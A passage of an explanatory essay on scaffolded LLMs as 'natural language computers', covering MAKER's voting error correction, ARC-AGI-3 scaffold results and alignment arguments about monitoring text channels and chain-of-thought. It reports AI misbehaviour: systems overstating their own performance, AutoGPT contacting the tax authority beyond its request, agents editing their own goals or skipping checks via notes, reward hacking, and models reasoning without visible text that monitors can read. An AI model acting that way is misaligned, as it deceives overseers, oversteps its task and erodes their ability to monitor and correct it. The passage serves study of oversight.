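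A lead of four takes about 4.1 valid replies per step, so the system goes from certain failure to near-certain success for roughly four times the cost. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But this works only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, almost every reply would contain an error. The researchers' cost formula implies that a 90% chance of success would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

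For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and set k to 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A lead of three was enough because the model made errors in only about 1 in 1,000 short replies.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. A few steps had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most probable answer to a step is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Discarding suspect replies helped by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting also needs some variation between replies, so the researchers set the temperature to zero for the first vote and 0.1 for the others.

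The task was unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model only had to carry out a plan. They acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle without any model. Under the supplied strategy, every position has exactly one correct next move, which suited a voting scheme that counted answers together only if they matched exactly. Three good summaries of a chapter would not match, so each would get one vote and none would take the lead.

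The researchers suggest using an LLM to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that adds another unreliable operation. MAKER shows that error correction works very well for calls with one exact answer. Millidge's semantic codes would also have to work for calls that have no single exact answer.

Some tasks allow a better check than voting. Each visual puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark comes with worked examples, so agents can test a program for solving the puzzle by running it on them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents independently write and test such programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Two programs that look completely different can both pass the test.

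### Many simple prompts or a few complex ones

Processor designers have long disagreed about whether a CPU should have a small set of simple instructions (RISC) or a larger set of instructions that each do more (CISC). Millidge thought RISC had won for CPUs but LLMs were closer to CISC, because a prompt can ask for almost anything. He expected developers to have a similar argument about whether to chain many simple prompts or use a few complex ones.

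MAKER uses extremely simple prompts, but training has mostly favoured complex ones. In 2023 a developer might have told the model to think step by step, then used a second call to criticise the answer and a third to correct it. Millidge called techniques like these the assembly instructions of the new machine. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company now trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool. One call can therefore include a plan, a draft and a correction, although people outside the company cannot read that reasoning in full.

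Simple prompts are still useful now that reasoning models exist. GPT-5, for example, was far better at comparing pairs of lines when it could divide the work into smaller calls. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests on single moves, small models without reasoning training made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Simple prompts work best when someone can specify the steps in advance, but complex prompts are more useful when finding the steps is part of the problem.

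### One model in different scaffolds

Results from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show that a model's performance still varies between reasonable scaffolds, which means training has not absorbed everything a scaffold does. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests every company's models in the same simple scaffold, but also reports results with scaffolds adapted to one company's models.

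The table's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

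Strands Agents, which develops scaffolding software, reports an even larger gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 99.95% in the company's scaffold compared with a listed score of 30.16%. This evidence is weaker because the company was testing its own product and may have used different games.

The main difference between the two setups is memory. The standard scaffold discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The version OpenAI tested also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's adapted scaffold kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. With both changes, the score almost tripled and the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives only the combined effect, so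 we don't know how much each change contributed.

For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 in the adapted scaffold, compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

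The adapted scaffold mostly preserved text that the model was already producing and that OpenAI had trained it to use, so these results do not show that a clever scaffold can replace a capable model. In Millidge's terms, the standard scaffold erased part of the working memory after each operation. Models are now trained to do much of the reasoning themselves, but the scaffold still has to carry that reasoning from one call to the next.

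Scaffolds can do more than preserve reasoning. Frieder entered the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running on a single graphics card. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remained available when the context window was full. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many choices about design, training and how to run the model, not to any single component.

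Models can now also write part of the scaffold. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

Xu and colleagues argue that some functions should never move into the model, because they have to work whatever text it produces. Their examples are a $5 spending limit, a fallback plan for when an outside service fails, and a record that proves to a regulator that a check took place. The argument is sound, because a model that stays within a spending limit 99.9% of the time will still sometimes overspend, and a few lines of ordinary code can prevent that every time.

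### Models as hardware

Millidge called LLMs "cognitive hardware". They are expensive and slow to produce, and hard to inspect or to repair after release, but one model can run many different programs. He expected most innovation to shift to scaffolds, which are much cheaper to write and change, and he expected scaffolds to become easier to move from one model to another.

Developers can now move a scaffold to a different model, but performance often drops. Frieder's system ran a Qwen model in Codex, the software that OpenAI built for its own coding agent. But the best ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on features specific to one provider, such as stored reasoning that only the provider can read. Xu and colleagues point out that a CPU's instruction set stays stable for decades, while every new LLM is effectively a new processor. They propose a "hardware abstraction layer", which would translate between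 the agent's program and whichever model it uses. Developers would still have to retest the agent after each change of model, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on the next.

The hardware label fits closed models better than open ones, because people can alter an open model in ways they can't alter a finished CPU. Frieder removed parts of the Qwen model, stored much of the rest at three bits per number and trained it further. In one ARC-AGI-3 entry, the system switched to newly trained weights six hours into the run.

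Millidge also predicted that scaffolds would send each operation to the smallest and cheapest model able to do it. Companies now sell models for this kind of division, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. But a model with a lower price per call can cost more overall if the scaffold has to correct more errors. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps with MAKER's voting method, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of eight votes, or about ten calls per step. A model that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of three, or about three calls per step, so it would cost 40% less overall even at twice the price per call.

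Meyerson and colleagues made a similar calculation when they chose gpt-4.1-mini. Among the commercial models they tested, it had the lowest estimated cost for the whole puzzle, although gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini had the lowest error rate.

Millidge forecast an industry like chip-making, with a few competing firms and limited margins. The forecast has held up only in part, but he was right about the competition. Mowshowitz reports that the leading models tied on one general index when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran just below its maximum setting. In most of the comparisons OpenAI published, its models matched Anthropic's best scores at a much lower price.

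The expectation that there would be only a few firms holds up less well, because the chip industry has no equivalent of open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, whereas every chip has to be manufactured. The argument about margins was also weak from the start, because high fixed costs and a real cost per unit do not prevent high margins. Nvidia, a chip company, had a gross margin of about 75% in its 2025 financial year, which is typical of a software company. Strong competition can prevent high margins, and cheap open models add to that competition.

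Millidge thought that spending on a single training run would reach its limit within five to ten years, at roughly $10 billion. After that, progress would have to come from better chips and more efficient use of data and parameters. The earliest date for that limit is April 2028, so it is too soon to judge the forecast.

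## How alignment researchers have used the idea

*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* contains almost no argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Millidge's clearest remark about it is in his reply to the commenter who asked about images. He wrote that the parts of a future system might exchange embeddings instead of text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a network uses internally, and they can represent a picture as easily as a word. In 2023, however, developers were making models write out their intermediate steps. Millidge thought this was good for interpretability (seeing what a system is doing) and steering (correcting it), but he added that the trend "may reverse."

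Other researchers made far more of the same observation. Their hopeful argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. A goal or plan that lasts longer than one call therefore has to be in text that the scaffold stores or passes on.
2. That text is in ordinary language, because the model reads and writes ordinary language.
3. A person, or another model acting as a checker, can read the text before the next call.
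4. If the goal or plan is wrong, that person can stop the program or rewrite the sentence.

A person could read all of the book summariser's 20 chapter summaries in under ten minutes, but nobody could check the trillions of arithmetic operations behind each one.

### Watching the channels between calls

Paul Colognese gave the most explicit version in May 2023, using Millidge's definition of a scaffolded LLM. He assumed that a single model call could not successfully pursue a harmful objective, so the danger would come from the system as a whole. He called each route text takes between calls, memory and tools an "information channel", and pointed out that an overseer can watch all of them. To achieve anything in the world, a system has to act, check the result and adjust. He inferred that information about the system's objective must keep passing through the channels, where an overseer could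 notice it and shut the system down.

This works only if the text stays readable. Colognese thought it would by default, since nothing in a system like AutoGPT rewarded unreadable text. But he warned that training the whole system for performance might favour text that works better for the model than for a human reader, and he suspected that systems without such training would not stay competitive. This is a serious weakness because safety would then depend on developers giving up a commercial advantage.

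### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a broader case in 2023 for what they call language agents. They did not build on Millidge's account, but theirs resembles it because both use the system described in the generative agents paper as their main example.

Their argument starts from two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the developer's formula for success does not match what the developer wants. Researchers who wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In goal misgeneralisation, the formula is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Agents trained to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys when few chests were left to open.

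Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent avoids both problems. A user can ask it in English to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and the LLM has enough common sense to rule out flipping a brick and to treat spare keys as useless. The agent's beliefs, goals and plans are sentences in a file, so people can read them. The network that writes the sentences remains opaque, but a person's stated reasons also come from neurons that are opaque.

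They then applied the argument to Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence at about 10%. Each row of the table assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
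| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The philosophers describe the overall change as about one order of magnitude, although their two examples are a 200-fold and a fivefold reduction. The percentages illustrate the argument and are not evidence for it. They do show how much the totals depend on readable text, because in the third row the philosophers assume that people can detect a dangerous plan by reading it. Without that row's reduction, the totals rise to 0.5% and 3.7%.

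The reductions in the first two rows have also become harder to defend. In the language agents of 2023, the goal was in the prompt, and the model had not been trained with a reward function to pursue it. Developers now train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often on the tasks that agents perform, so a badly chosen reward can shape the model even when the goal in the prompt is perfectly worded. Common sense has not solved the problem of working out what users want either, since Mowshowitz still found GPT-6.2 Astra poor at it.

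Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the objection that a future LLM might develop goals of its own. They replied that the LLM in a language agent has no information that its outputs drive an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people would see it. The first point is out of date, since companies now train models to work inside particular scaffolds, but the point about memory still holds to some extent.

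They were less worried by a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave reasons for an answer without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had influenced it. They could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and they thought that language agents would not receive biased prompts. But an agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, and the model has no reliable way to separate that text from its instructions.

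### A brain instead of a computer

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, published his version of the idea in April 2023, a week after Millidge's essay. He recommended the essay, and Millidge had commented on his draft, but Herd called these systems language model cognitive architectures, after the models of the mind that psychologists build from separate parts that work together.

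| Part of the system | Millidge | Herd |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | Processor | Fast, automatic thinking |
| Context window | RAM | Working memory |
| External memory | Disk | Episodic memory, which holds past experiences |
| Scaffold | Program | Executive function, which sets goals and checks progress |

A processor has no goals, so a programmer looks for them in the program. Herd compared scaffolded LLMs with a brain instead, and expected them to form subgoals, get distracted and change their view of what matters, as a mind can. He proposed writing ethical goals into the top-level prompt next to the practical ones, and having the scaffold repeat them often enough to keep the system on course. The system would also check its plans against these goals and ask for human review when a plan might conflict with them.

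Herd thought the main advantage was that the approach would take little extra work, because companies were likely to build such systems anyway and would have to make them follow instructions to sell them. He did not consider it a complete solution, because it relies on the LLM having no goals of its own. A capable system would also produce far more text than people could read, so they would need other software to find the important parts.

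Herd also worried that treating scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers, as Millidge did, would speed up progress in capabilities by giving developers a more systematic way to build them. Experiments with scaffolds are cheap, so individuals and small companies could contribute, and each improvement to memory or planning would make the others more useful. Herd judged that the benefits for alignment probably outweighed the harm of having less time. The worry is reasonable, although it is hard to tell how much the essay contributed to progress. MemGPT, for example, took the idea of virtual memory directly from operating systems.

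### Fowler's less obvious concerns

Stephen Fowler replied to the optimists in June 2023. He adopted Millidge's definition and extended it to "multi-core" systems, which use several LLMs. He agreed that passing information in natural language helps safety, but raised three concerns.

Anyone could copy an open-source scaffold, change its prompts and publish the result, and others would then copy the versions that seemed most capable. Fowler compared this to evolution. What spreads is whatever makes people copy the code, even if programmers think they are selecting for usefulness. A system that slightly overstated its own performance in its reports might therefore spread without anyone intending it. Companies now produce the leading coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, so the selection pressure comes less from programmers copying code and more from customers, who can also mistake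 a confident report for a good result.

Fowler's second concern was that a sentence may not mean the same thing to the model as to a person reading it, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. He cited "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably. He also spent a few hours looking for ordinary-looking prompts that would trigger unwanted behaviour in a simple scaffolded LLM and found none, which is weak evidence either way. The more familiar problem is ambiguity, where an instruction is readable but doesn't specify how far the system should go. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported that when he asked AutoGPT only to find advisers advertising tax avoidance schemes, it also tried to alert the UK tax authority.

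Fowler's third concern was that clearly labelled parts, which make a system easier to inspect, also make it easier for the system to change itself. A neural network whose goal was stored somewhere among billions of weights would have to understand those weights before it could change the goal. In a scaffolded LLM, the goal may be a line in a text file. An agent might, harmlessly, notice that its memory database was on the cheapest plan and upgrade it. The scaffold can prevent many such changes, because ordinary code controls which files the model may write to. But developers increasingly want agents to improve their own notes and tools, and each such permission makes Fowler's concern more pressing.

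### What to call the system

A LessWrong commenter objected to the name "scaffolded LLM". Programs use system calls to have the operating system open files or send data, but nobody describes a word processor as a "scaffolded system call". In the commenter's view, a program that uses an LLM is still just a program that people can read and debug, with an unreliable component handling some steps. The commenter's example was Cognitive Emulation, a proposal from Conjecture, Millidge's employer at the time, to build AI that relies as little as possible on what happens inside each model call.

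The name matters because it suggests where to look for the system's goals. The objection is right about the book summariser, whose code fixes every step, but it fits an agent of 2026 less well, because the model chooses the steps and the code mostly carries them out. Such an agent's code shows what the model is allowed to do, but not what it will try to do.

### Reasoning without visible text

Reasoning models now plan and correct their work within one call, so much less of that work passes through the channels that Colognese wanted to watch. Whether people can still follow the work depends on the chain of thought that the model writes.

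Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called a model's written chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitors that read this text can be far more effective than those that see only actions and outputs. Korbak gave an architectural reason in a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, so on a hard problem it must write down intermediate results. In Millidge's terms, a processor has to write these results to working memory, where people can read them, but it needs to do so less as it gets stronger.

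OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) used two measures to study how monitorability changes as models develop. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, which improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. In March 2026, OpenAI had found controllability surprisingly low, and lower still after more post-training, which it considered good news for monitoring. The November results are less reassuring, because reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they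 become more intelligent.

The first result is a particular problem for the hopeful argument. Developers measure text prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model is less uncertain about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence suggesting that lower perplexity consistently makes models better at reasoning without text. Since every developer wants lower perplexity, they can make visible reasoning less necessary without intending to.

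Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the ability to solve problems without written working by the time a person would need for the same task. In tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks, the best, such as GPT-5.5, were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has since found that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best model it had tested before.

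Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that researchers had already noticed in September that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Pachocki and their colleagues had asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

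Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. If an answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the reasoning makes it certain, the mutual information is one bit. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful to a monitor, and it also helped with models they had not altered in this way. This is encouraging, but the reward applies to what a model writes. It does not remove the ability to solve a problem without writing.

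The reversal that Millidge allowed for has therefore begun, but mainly within single model calls. A project that takes days still relies on notes, files and messages to other agents, which people can read. Colognese's assumption that one call cannot do much by itself has held up worst.

### A fixed model with a changing memory

Notes and files also create a problem for anyone who wants to test an agent before releasing it. A processor that never changes can still behave differently if what it reads from storage changes. If M is the model, m its memory, x a new request and y the reply, then

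yₜ = M(mₜ, xₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ),

where U is the rule for updating the memory. M stays the same throughout, but a test before release covers only its behaviour with the memories that the testers thought to include. Schuurmans could test all 29 of his machine's prompts, but a notes file of just 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible contents.

Suppose an agent handling refunds learns that a certain check usually finds nothing, and writes a note to skip it for regular customers. The next day it loads the note and follows it. The model hasn't changed since it passed the test, but the system now treats customers differently.

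Herd took up this problem in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). He argued that developers will build agents that can learn on the job because they will be more useful. Most of what these agents learn will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in, but a new belief can change how an agent applies its values. If an agent that aims to help people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, it will act differently even though its stated goal is the same. Such beliefs are hard to block without also blocking useful ones. Herd offered little evidence that these changes were already happening, beyond anecdotes about chatbots that began to describe themselves as self-aware. He proposed testing the idea by giving simple agents a memory and watching how their beliefs develop in a text-based virtual world.

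A six-part series on continual learning, published on LessWrong in 2026, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes lasting changes while in use. It lists five places where these changes can occur: the model's weights, context window, stored memories, scaffold and tools. In Millidge's account, only the weights belong to the processor. Coding agents already change in some of the other places through their files of notes and skills.

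The authors expect testing before release to become less informative, because testers cannot easily reproduce months of accumulated experience. A bad idea could also spread between agents that share a memory. But memories in plain language give overseers more to read, and may help an agent report accurately on what it has done. The authors therefore want developers to keep safety-critical learning in text where possible, and to continue testing agents after release. However, frequent testing may be too expensive, and agents that learn only through text may lose out to agents that also update their weights.
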